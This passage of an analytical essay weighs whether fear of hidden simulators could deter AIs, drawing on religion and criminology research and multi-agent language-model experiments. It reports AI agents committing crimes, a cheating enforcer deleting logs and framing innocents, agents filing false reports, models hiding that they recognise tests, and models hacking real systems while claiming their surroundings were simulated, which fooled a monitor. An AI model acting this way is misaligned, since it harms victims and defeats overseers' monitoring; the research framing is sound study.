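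The most common answer also depends on who is asked. One of Critch's readers, a longtime Parisian, would have gone to the square in front of Notre-Dame. When he asked Google's Gemini, the answer was the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French.

Other readers questioned whether every civilisation would recognise the question about stealing. A civilisation that robs outsiders but not its own members might treat stealing from outsiders and stealing from members as separate questions. Critch replied that such a civilisation already understands why stealing is bad within a group, and can see that the same argument applies between groups. Another reader imagined a civilisation whose countless agents all served one superintelligence. These agents might take resources from each other whenever it was efficient, and never think of stealing as a moral issue. Critch replied that he was describing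 what beings would say if they were trying to agree on the question, and wasn't assuming that real civilisations were trying to.

That answer protects Critch's argument but limits its use as a deterrent. He distinguishes recognising a norm from endorsing it and from obeying it, and a simulator could recognise that most civilisations would call stealing bad without caring whether anyone steals. The deterrent depends on how many simulators would actually punish the AI. Suppose that 90 civilisations in 100 disapprove of raiding and ten admire it. If one in 20 of those that disapprove would punish an AI for raiding, and half of those that admire it would punish an AI for restraint, then on average 4.5 civilisations would punish raiding and five would punish restraint. The AI should then be slightly more afraid of showing restraint, even though most civilisations would approve of it.

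These numbers are invented, but decent civilisations may well be less willing to punish. Critch argues that the norms he describes are tolerant, and that it would be bad for one civilisation to invade another to impose its values. A simulator that respected boundaries would also have to think hard before creating a mind without its consent and then hurting it for failing a test. Critch does think a civilisation that ignores widely shared moral principles is more likely to have its simulation shut down. Decent simulators might find that penalty easier to justify than torture, but it would not deter an AI that cared only about base reality.

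## What human societies show about sanctions and unseen punishers

Many people already believe that an unseen god or spirit watches them and may punish them, even for a theft committed in private. Such a being is the closest human parallel to Bostrom's simulator, and researchers can measure how believers behave.

The review *Religion and Morality* describes a leading theory of why such beliefs spread. Neighbours in a small village soon find out who the thief is, but in a town full of strangers a thief can stay anonymous. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan and colleagues argue that belief in a watchful god discouraged cheats, so groups with such gods prospered and their beliefs spread. *Fear of supernatural punishment harmonises human societies with nature* adds that believers avoid the burden of punishing offenders themselves, the same burden that weakened good rules in Axelrod's model.

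### Coins for distant believers

In 2016, Purzycki and colleagues published a test of part of this theory, with 591 people at eight field sites. Each player sat alone with 30 coins, two cups and a two-coloured die. One cup was for a stranger of the same religion in a distant village, and the other was for the player or a fellow believer nearby. For each coin, the player silently chose a cup, then rolled the die. If it showed one colour, the coin went into the chosen cup. If it showed the other, the coin went into the opposite cup. Players could cheat by pretending to have chosen differently, and nobody would know. But honest players would put 15 coins in each cup on average, so the researchers could detect cheating in a group without catching any individual. People who described their god as more watchful and punishing gave more to the distant stranger.

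Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, extended the work to 2,228 people, including the original 591. They added the dictator game, in which players divide ten coins as they like. They scored each player's god from 0 to 1 using the player's answers to four yes-or-no questions about whether the god could and would watch and punish people. When players could keep the coins themselves, a score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 26 per cent higher odds of a coin going to the stranger (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 49 per cent). For someone who would otherwise give the stranger 13 of the 30 coins, that is between one and two more. In the dictator game, the same difference in score was associated with giving about 1.25 more of the ten coins.

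How generously a god rewarded people made no clear difference. *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where university students who believed in an angry, punitive God cheated less on an academic task and those who believed in a comforting, forgiving God cheated more. This is some evidence against Matolcsi's reliance on promised rewards, although his reward depends on good behaviour and a forgiving God's kindness may not.

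These are correlations, and people who care about fairness may imagine stricter gods. To test for cause and effect, Lang and colleagues reminded some players of their moralising god, for example by having them play inside a temple. These players gave distant believers no more than players who received no reminder did, but somewhat more than players reminded of a less moralistic local god. Lang and colleagues point out that most believers already split the coins almost equally, which left little room for improvement. Other experiments have had mixed results. Ge and colleagues found no clear association between belief in supernatural punishment and donations, while Townsend and colleagues found that reminders of such punishment made the Ik of Uganda give more to a needy member of their community.

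The effect also faded when the stranger belonged to another religion. In that case, believing in a more punishing god made no reliable difference to how much players in the die game kept for themselves. Similarly, an AI might fear a simulator but still rob neighbours it thought the simulator didn't care about.

Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023), in *Gods are watching and so what?*, used the same data to test whether what a god cares about affects how fairly people play. Participants had listed what angered their god, and the researchers counted how many of the answers concerned helping or harming others. At a few sites, people who gave only such answers were about five percentage points more likely to put a coin in the stranger's cup than people who gave none. Even there the true effect could have been zero, and the researchers found no reliable pattern across the 15 societies. Belief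 in a god who knew a great deal and punished people still tended to go with fairer play.

Perhaps a general sense of being watched matters more than any particular commandment, because people already know from their neighbours what counts as fair. An AI that suspects an unknown simulator is watching has no such guide. But Bendixen and colleagues also suggest that people may not think their gods care about coin games. If so, the study is weak evidence of how a god's wishes affect behaviour elsewhere.

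### Whether the gods or the large societies came first

If fear of gods made large-scale cooperation possible, it should have appeared before large societies did. Watts and colleagues tested this in 2015 on 96 Austronesian cultures, which stretch from Madagascar to Easter Island. Related cultures may have inherited both their gods and rule by chiefs from a common ancestor, so treating them as independent cases would exaggerate the evidence. *Pulotu*, a paper on the database behind the study, explains how researchers can use a family tree of the cultures' languages to correct for this and estimate which traits developed first.

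According to Scientific American's *Complex Societies Evolved without Belief in All-Powerful Deity*, a general belief in supernatural punishment tended to come before political complexity, while belief in supreme gods came after it. The finding about supreme gods is based on very few cases. Nautilus' *Which Comes First, Big Cities or Big Gods?* reports that 37 of the cultures had a general belief in supernatural punishment and 22 were highly complex, but only six had a moralising high god.

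Whitehouse and a large team (2019) looked for the same sequence in world history, using the Seshat databank's records of 414 societies in 30 regions. They reported that moralising gods tended to appear only after a society had grown past about a million people. On this account, belief in such gods didn't create large societies but may have helped hold multi-ethnic empires together.

The result depended on how the team had treated gaps in the records. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that 61 per cent of the data points on moralising gods were missing, mostly for smaller populations. Whitehouse's team had counted every gap as a society without such gods. When the critics used only the recorded data, or filled the gaps by standard methods, the order reversed and the gods came first, according to the preprint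 of their critique. Retraction Watch reports that Whitehouse's team accepted that its findings were less robust than it had claimed, and retracted the paper in 2021.

It later published a corrected and expanded analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, and reported that the main findings still hold. In *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023) criticised every stage of a related analysis, from data production to reporting, and considered the question unresolved.

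Societies with no record of moralising gods may still have had them. *The moralization bias of gods' minds* found that people often think even their minor local gods punish theft, murder and deceit, and that Hadza foragers in Tanzania think two of their deities care about such acts. If small societies commonly have moralising gods that nobody recorded, belief in these gods can't by itself explain why some societies grew large.

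A belief in supernatural punishment can survive even if it doesn't make people cooperate. In *Prosocial religions as folk-technologies of mutual policing*, Fitouchi, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that people promote such beliefs because they think they will make others cooperate, whether or not they do. Their account also covers religions that serve to extort benefits from people. AIs could have the same motive, since one that privately thought simulators unlikely would still gain if its neighbours feared them.

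### Certainty and severity

In the compliance condition, probability and severity are almost interchangeable. If the chance of the penalty is one in a thousand, the loss must exceed 999 times the gain, and making the penalty ten times worse has almost the same effect as making it ten times more likely. Criminologists have found that people respond very differently to the two changes.

Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews this research and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of what follows. He relies mainly on five studies:

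- In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive for people to pay overdue fines.
- California threatened people who had two convictions for serious crimes with at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of similar people with only one such conviction.
- In Richmond, Virginia, much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on homicide.
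- In Florida, young people did not commit noticeably fewer crimes when they turned 18 and became liable to adult penalties.
- In a national survey, young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached adulthood, with no convincing change in how much crime they reported committing.

The last result explains why Nagin writes of the certainty of being caught, not just of being punished. Someone who is arrested can lose the respect of family and friends, their job and their standing, whatever the court decides. Tyler (2024) likewise ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. On the death penalty, the institute cites the National Academy of Sciences' finding that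 existing research couldn't show whether executions raise or lower the murder rate.

Nagin thinks that lengthening a sentence deters less the longer the sentence already is. Impatience is one possible reason. Suppose someone cares about each year only 80 per cent as much as the year before. A ten-year sentence then counts for about 4.5 full years and a twenty-year sentence for about 4.9, so doubling the sentence adds only 11 per cent. Even an endless sentence would count for no more than five. To deter an equally impatient AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being punished, a simulator would have to make each year of punishment about 200 times as bad as the theft was good, even if the punishment never stopped. A perfectly patient AI would count every year in full, so a long punishment could make up for a low probability.

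The evidence on belief in gods doesn't show that improbable threats deter people. Someone who is sure that God sees everything expects certain detection, even if the punishment comes only after death. The coin games therefore show the effect of a strong belief in being watched, but not how people would respond to a one-in-a-thousand suspicion. Prison research doesn't cover such long odds or such extreme penalties either. But if AIs responded as people do, an enforcer would deter more by making its surveillance believable than by threatening a worse punishment.

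### Punishment among equals

People also punish one another directly, even at their own expense. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, studied this with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The students played ten rounds by computer in anonymous groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained overall. If everyone contributed everything, each player ended the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributed.

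In one version, players could also see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. The table shows average contributions, out of 20, in five of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

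Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them. It made no significant difference in the other five, mainly because some players punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities people punished generous players as harshly as free riders. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment.

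Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players never learned who had punished them, but they had reason to suspect the generous players, and people who had just been punished tended to punish more of them in the next round. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. The players were students from one or two cities per country, so this pattern can't show that better courts would have prevented antisocial punishment. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the damage it does may help to explain why modern states discourage revenge and reserve punishment for themselves.

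A central enforcer also has problems, especially if it gains by punishing. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes an experiment with 950 people in which one player received $20 and chose whether to keep it all or share it equally with another. A third player could take $5 or $10 from the first, whatever the first had decided. People cooperated less when they knew that the third player would receive a bonus for punishing. Presumably they saw less point in behaving well if the punisher could profit from punishing them anyway. A simulator that saves computing power by switching its targets off similarly gains by punishing.

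Free punishment can be harmful too. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, groups of ten sometimes earned more when punishing someone cost a cent or two than when it cost nothing, partly because people who could punish for free did it so much that the whole group suffered. A simulator that loses almost nothing by punishing might also punish too much.

### What could carry over to AIs

An AI wouldn't need human feelings to respond to the penalties in Boston. Players there spent an average of 2.74 tokens to punish someone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. If all three of the other players had contributed that much more and punished at this rate, the free rider would lose about 25 tokens, while the most anyone can gain by holding back is 12. An AI that cared only about its own tokens would contribute if it expected the others to punish it this way.

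The willingness to punish is harder to reproduce in AIs. Herrmann and colleagues attribute it to the anger people feel when someone exploits them or breaks a norm of fairness. The reasoning of the chain-store game implies that purely self-interested players who knew there were ten rounds would never pay to punish anyone. The AIs' designers would have to supply a substitute for anger, for example by writing retaliation into the AIs' code.

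Revenge might carry over from human societies to AIs even if AIs feel no resentment. An AI that expects its neighbours to punish it again can retaliate to make punishing it less worthwhile. A hidden simulator, like a god, is safe from retaliation.

Among people, much of the deterrent effect of punishment comes from guilt and shame. In earlier experiments cited by Herrmann and colleagues, expressions of disapproval without a fine could persuade low contributors to give more. In Nagin's account, much of the fear of arrest is fear of what other people will think. An AI might care about its reputation because its neighbours refuse to deal with thieves, but a simulator's secret punishment wouldn't damage the AI's reputation in base reality.

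People also usually learn to fear God from parents and teachers, and practise their religion with others, rather than reaching that fear by estimating a probability. Whitehouse's retracted paper reported that standardised rituals generally came before moralising gods. That would fit the idea that a community has to share its beliefs before it can rely on them, but doubts about the data make this weak evidence. An AI that merely calculates that it might be in a simulation has no community to reinforce the belief, and it can revise its estimate whenever it learns something new. However, AIs that could inspect one another's code might be able to check whether other AIs really believe, which worshippers have to take on trust.

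## What experiments and incidents with AI agents show

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on language models. They usually give several copies of a model their own instructions and memory, then let them act in a simulated town or market where breaking a rule can bring a penalty.

A simpler method is to ask a model to imagine the penalty. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models play 10,000 invented people, with ages, incomes and religions based on national statistics. Each made one-off choices, such as whether to shoplift from a luxury store or hit someone with a bottle in a bar. The researchers also varied the punishment each person expected, over six levels. Crime rose sharply when they told the model that people rarely got into trouble, and fell steadily as the expected punishment grew.

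The levels changed both the likelihood and the severity of punishment, so the result can't show which mattered. The model was also playing a human being, and may only have repeated descriptions in its training data of how people respond to the law. Its imitation of people isn't always accurate. In one of the two models' simulations, 12 per cent of the people in a rich country committed the assault, where the real rate is about 0.26 per cent.

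### Punishment in a simulated town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) imposed actual penalties. Their ten agents lived in a town where they could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate and rob one another or burn down buildings. The researchers ran all ten on a Grok model because, in another company's earlier simulation, a town of Grok agents had turned violent and lost all its inhabitants within four days.

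The researchers varied how certain punishment was. In some towns, reports of intimidation succeeded about 49 per cent of the time and reports of punching 30 per cent, to match how often such crimes lead to legal action in New South Wales. In others, every action left a signed entry in a permanent record, so any accurate report succeeded. The researchers told the agents which rule applied.

At first, agents could report a crime only at the police station, and few of them went there. Over five runs of each kind, the towns with uncertain proof had 267 crimes and those with certain proof had 260, while towns with no punishment had only 191. The researchers then let agents report from anywhere, and the agents reported about a third of all crimes. With the permanent record, 92 per cent of reports succeeded, compared with 42 per cent without it. There were 118 crimes with the record and 154 without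 it, and the run with the record had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs.

One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. It had an instruction in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more of the conflict it wanted. After a penalty, the offender typically committed its next crime within one game hour. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain.

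The drop from 28 to 11 fits Nagin's conclusion that certainty deters people. But the researchers had told the agents in the second group that a reported crime was "always proven". That announcement, which a hidden simulator can't make, may have caused the drop.

The penalties were also too small to deter an agent that weighed gains against losses. An act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay, and a successful report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported, Hyland-Wood and colleagues put the expected loss at about 69 points with the record and 34 without it. For the expected loss to exceed the gain, the penalty would have had to be above about 240 points with the record and 500 without it. The study therefore doesn't show that Anchor would have ignored a penalty that met the compliance condition, although Anchor's reasoning suggests that it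 wasn't weighing gains against losses at all.

Reporting a crime was dangerous. In the runs where agents could report from anywhere, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. A simulator that sees everything avoids this problem because it doesn't need witnesses.

Blocking harmful actions worked better than punishing them. When software blocked all four kinds of crime, as Forethought's nightwatchman would, no crimes occurred in eight runs, although Anchor tried to commit them 109 times. But the block has to cover every harmful action. In one run, the researchers allowed a limited amount of each crime, and agents that had used up their allowance of intimidation turned to punching.

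### A dishonest referee

In all these towns, an honest program kept the records and judged the reports. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the town. While that organisation was honest, nobody committed a crime. When the researchers made it cheat, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, all by Anchor, and deleted them from the log. It upheld none of the agents' 42 complaints but all 55 of the false accusations it had arranged against innocent agents. None of these tricks worked when each organisation checked the record for itself.

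The two honest organisations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, whereas the researchers had expected the victims to give up on reporting or to strike back. No agent proposed removing anyone from the cheating organisation, though the rules allowed it.

A simulator is also an enforcer that nobody can check. If it punished the innocent as readily as the guilty, an AI that understood this would have no reason to obey. These agents didn't draw that conclusion, which suggests that current models may go on trusting a corrupt enforcer for some time. However, they had only two game days to work it out, and they all ran on the same model. The researchers had also designed the record system that did so well, so they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run to limit the effect of this conflict of interest.

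### False accusations

Agents can corrupt enforcement without controlling it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), half of the agents in each group were "good" and half "bad". Some of the bad agents had instructions to win at all costs. Others had no such instructions, but the researchers had trained them on bad advice and insecure code, training that is known to make models misbehave more widely. The agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. At first, any agent could have another removed from the game just by reporting it.

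The specially trained agents learned to use this rule against their rivals. In marketing and the chatbot contest they filed many false reports, and the rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In fishing their reports were mostly accurate, presumably because a neighbour that took too many fish left fewer for them. People in some of Herrmann's cities also punished generous players, but their motive was probably revenge, whereas the agents' motive was competition.

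Ye and Steinhardt found that having a small language model check each report helped in all 12 combinations of game and bad agent. Removing agents that filed false reports worked very well against some of the most aggressive liars. But it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes, and in one combination the results were worse than chance.

The most dependable remedy gave each agent a reputation as a witness and made every false report more damaging than the last. If an agent has filed *v* true reports and *f* false ones, its reputation is

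(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

where *k* sets how harshly the system treats false reports. With *k* = 3, a new agent starts at 2/3 and falls to 1/3 after one false report, 1/6 after two and about 1/10 after three. The system checks an accusation only when the accusers' reputations add up to at least 2/3, so a known liar can't trigger a check alone. This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

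The escalating penalty lowers an agent's credibility as a witness. The study measured how accurately each method identified the agents to remove, not whether the prospect of removal made agents behave better. It shows that a civilisation of AIs that relied on its members to report one another would need protection from false reports, even if only some members were misaligned.

### Whether models will pay to punish

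*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would choose to be subject to sanctions. Seven copies of a model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group where they couldn't. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

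| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (earlier experiment) | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium setting) | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through problems at length before answering, mostly avoided the group with sanctions. About 69 per cent of the time it contributed a quarter of its tokens or less, often arguing that this maximised its own payoff. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, chose the group with sanctions every time at its medium setting, and contributed only about half its tokens. Every model preferred rewards to punishment, unlike the people in the earlier experiment.

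These models date from early 2025 or before, and the contrast between reasoning and other models may not have lasted. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models nearly always defected in one-off social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

### Punishment compared with contracts and mediation

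Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared punishment with other institutions on the same task. They put 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 in a market for 200 rounds. Each agent produced one of three goods but benefited only from the other two, so it had to trade. It could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. During the game, they added 16 agents that always cheated.

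Tewolde and colleagues used six models to compare a different set of institutions on four standard dilemmas. Their scores run from 0 per cent if everyone defects to 100 per cent if everyone cooperates. The institutions common to both studies are contracts, mediation and reputation.

| Institution | Market: total benefit per honest agent | Four dilemmas: gains from cooperation achieved |
|---|---|---|
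| None | 1,209 | 7% |
| Mediation | 1,556 | 70% |
| Contracts | 1,130 | 80% |
| Reputation | 1,105 | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | not tested | 59% |
| Freedom to drop trading partners | 1,352 | not tested |
| Central regulator with fines | 1,288 | not tested |
| Court that hears complaints | 852 | not tested |
| Punishment by other agents | 685 | not tested |

Punishment by other agents came last in the market, 43 per cent below having no institution. As in Guzman Piedrahita's game, an agent could spend 1 point to take 3 from another. Ng and Shen blame agents that left the punishing to others. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents that never punished should have done about as well as agents with no institution. The gap was already wide in the first 50 rounds (189 against 318), before any permanent cheats had arrived. Perhaps honest agents wasted points punishing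 one another, or became more reluctant to trade.

The central regulator was much more successful. It watched every trade and automatically warned, fined and then suspended offenders. Honest agents did slightly better with it than with no institution, and it shared the benefits most equally. This is some evidence that an automatic enforcer can avoid the problems of punishment among equals. But Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

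Mediation did well in both studies. When both sides delegated a trade to the mediator, neither could cheat, so there was nothing to punish. Contracts did best in the four dilemmas but fell below the baseline in the market, where agents had to negotiate and sign one for each exchange. Agents using contracts completed fewer than a quarter as many trades as agents with no institution, and broke about a fifth of the contracts that came due.

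The 59 per cent for repeated play is also relevant to recursive joint simulation, because Kovarik and colleagues proved that such simulation gives players the same incentives as repeated play. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation in this game if the chance of another round is at least one half, and the researchers set it at 0.8. When they calculated what would happen as the more successful models displaced the others, the result for repeated play rose to 99 per cent of the possible gains. Agents in a recursive joint simulation would also have to accept that they were probably simulated, which these players did not have to do.

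Models didn't always behave as the theory predicts. When they met a new partner each round and could see its record, they cooperated more if the game was likely to end sooner, even though this gave them less reason to protect their reputations. Giving them more information about a partner's earlier partners also made them cooperate less.

### Models that think someone is testing them

The enforcer was visible in all of these games. A hidden simulator has to rely on an agent's suspicion that someone is watching. The nearest equivalent in current models is their ability to recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports signs of it in the internal activity of all six models studied.

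Recognising a test often makes models behave better, but not reliably. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews several measurements. Models that mention being tested tend to act more safely. In one experiment, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, strengthening models' awareness of tests made some safer and others less safe. A 2026 experiment on open reasoning models found small effects at most.

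Developers worry about this because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may behave badly once deployed. A simulated deterrent depends on the same suspicion, but the suspicion has to last after deployment. The model must also suspect that someone will punish bad behaviour, and these studies didn't threaten the models with anything.

It is also becoming harder to tell when a model suspects a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When testers asked after a conversation whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5 per cent of evaluations and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 per cent. But the share of evaluations in which the model mentioned this unprompted fell from 11 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to add a "§" to its answer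 whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably detect this recognition from the model's internal activity.

### Models told that their surroundings are simulated

In incidents that Anthropic examined in September 2026, models broke into real systems during security exercises that were supposed to be simulated. The incidents show what can happen when a model thinks its actions have no real victims. The models could reach the systems because an error had connected the exercises to the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first explanation, published in July, attributed the attacks largely to the models' belief that their targets were part of the exercise.

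Anthropic later concluded that this interpretation had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. Claude Mythos 5, the model it found most worrying, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they weren't. Researchers reran the episode from various points and made the evidence clearer. The model then mentioned possible real harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. At several points, Mythos 5 had noted that its next step would work whether the system was real or simulated.

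Anthropic describes the two faults as biased reasoning and recklessness. The model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue, and it was willing to risk harm to finish its task. It was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but went ahead with the attack, assuming it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

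In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real system.

These incidents seem to conflict with the finding that models often behave better when they recognise a test, since the models in the security exercises also knew they were being tested. The difference is probably in what they expected the tester to care about. When a tester requests help with something harmful, a model can infer that it should refuse, whereas in a security exercise it succeeds by breaking in. Believing that a situation is simulated can therefore make an agent less restrained, unless it also expects someone to hold it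 to account for the harm.

A small extension of the compliance condition shows why. Suppose an AI gains *G* from a harmful act whether or not its world is real. Let *H* be how much it minds harming real victims, *s* its credence that it is in a simulation, *a* the chance that a simulator would punish the act, and *L* the loss from that punishment. The AI holds back if

(1 − *s*)*H* + *saL* > *G*.

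Raising *s* strengthens an AI's restraint only if *aL* is greater than *H*. Suppose *G* is 8, *H* is 10, *L* is 20 and *a* is one in ten. An AI that is sure its world is real holds back, because 10 is more than 8. If it becomes half convinced it is in a simulation, the left side falls to 6, which is less than 8, and the AI goes ahead. So an AI that already cares about its neighbours could become more dangerous to them if it starts to take the simulation hypothesis seriously.

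The formula also assumes that the AI estimates *s* and *a* honestly. Mythos 5's reasoning favoured whatever let it continue, and an AI that badly wanted its neighbours' energy might persuade itself that simulators don't mind theft. It might also persuade others. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the harm wasn't real. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally become less common in its newer models, and that more alignment training reduced it.

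### Simulation Theology

Habdank proposes teaching AIs that they live in a simulation, a worldview he calls "Simulation Theology". He starts from research on people with psychopathic traits, who may behave well under supervision and badly without it. According to Habdank, those who believe in a God who sees everything and will punish them commit far fewer antisocial acts, although the effect varies between groups. He wants to give AIs a similar belief in terms that would make sense to them.

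The story in Simulation Theology borrows from robotics, where engineers train thousands of virtual robots in a simulation and transfer what the robots learn to physical machines. In the story, a "Higher-Level Optimizer" in base reality is training humans in the same way, for missions far from home. The Optimizer might end the simulation if an AI harmed the humans, and this risk supplies the accountability that was missing in the security exercises.

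Simulation Theology remains untested. Habdank proposes ways to find out whether it would reduce deception but reports no trials on AI models. The experiments with sanctions don't show whether it would work. They used current or older models in games of at most a few hundred rounds, with points, tokens or a simulated life at stake and an enforcer that everyone knew about. None of the agents faced a threat from a simulator that might not exist.

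Donnelly and colleagues' work suggests how developers might instil such a belief. They taught their model to add the "§" by training it on about 164,000 invented documents about a company whose models did this. When they told the model that it was being evaluated, it added the sign to nearly every answer on a general knowledge test, but only 6 per cent and 0.4 per cent of the time on two tests in which it acted as an agent. A belief that a model acts on when answering questions may therefore have little effect when the model is carrying out a task, which is when it could do the most harm.

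Training might also only partly succeed. An AI that came to believe in the simulation but not in the Optimizer's concern for humans would have less reason for restraint than before. Habdank's paper is also public, so a capable AI could read that a human designed its worldview to control it.

Even an AI that believed all of it would have little reason to spare other AIs. The Optimizer cares about human development and intervenes as little as possible, so it would have no reason to punish an AI that took its neighbours' energy without affecting any humans.

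## How the threats could themselves cause suffering

The agents in these experiments lost points, tokens or their place in a game, but Elga's Philosophy Defense Force threatens to torture Dup. It can make that threat honestly only if Dup can feel pain, so a deterrent based on pain requires minds that can feel it.

The enforcer can't avoid causing suffering by making copies that feel nothing. A target that could feel pain would then know it wasn't a copy, and a target that couldn't would have no pain to fear. The copies therefore have to be as capable of suffering as the original. The enforcer also has a motive to make many of them, because each one adds to the target's doubt about whether it is a copy. Unlike a human tyrant, who can only hurt people who already exist, the enforcer can create as many victims as its computers can run.

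Saad (2023) warns in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* that cruel people could use simulations to create victims for themselves. In a footnote, he suggests deterring them by simulating agents with the same cruel impulses and punishing those that act on them. The real people would then have a reason to suspect that they were simulated too. The suggestion relies on Elga's argument. It also requires someone to create minds and hurt them, which is the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

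Other penalties may be gentler, such as switching a copy off or taking away its resources, and the AIs in a recursive joint simulation don't have to harm one another's copies at all. But switching off a mind that wants to go on living may also wrong it. A harsher penalty can make up for a target's weaker suspicion that it is in a simulation, so an enforcer has the most reason to threaten something terrible when its targets hardly believe it exists.

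### The defence that a perfect deterrent hurts nobody

A defender of deterrence can reply that nobody has to carry out a threat that works. A country whose missiles prevent every attack never fires them. Likewise, if every simulated target obeys, the enforcer hurts none of them and can treat them all well.

Suppose an enforcer runs a million simulated targets and 99 per cent of them obey. The threat works by most standards, but the enforcer still punishes the 10,000 targets that defy it. A country with missiles faces only a few opponents in one world, whereas the enforcer repeats the same confrontation a million times, so even a low failure rate leads to many punishments.

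The total suffering is

*N* × *f* × *T* × *I*,

where *N* is the number of simulated targets, *f* is the share that defy the threat, *T* is how long each punishment lasts for the mind that undergoes it, and *I* is how bad each year of it is compared with some standard, such as a year of severe pain in a human being. The table gives some invented examples.

| Simulated targets | Share that defy | Years of punishment each | Intensity | Total, in years of severe pain |
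|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1% | 1,000 | 1 | 10 million |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 1,000 | 10 | 1 billion |

A deterrent that fails a hundred times less often can still cause more suffering if the enforcer runs a thousand times as many targets. *T* could also be very large. If a computer runs a mind a thousand times faster than a human brain, a one-year punishment lasts a thousand years for the victim. As for *I*, Saad sees no reason to think that the worst pain animals and humans can feel is close to the worst a digital mind could feel.

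For the impatient offender described earlier, doubling a ten-year sentence adds only 11 per cent to the deterrent, but someone who serves the longer sentence suffers for twice as long.

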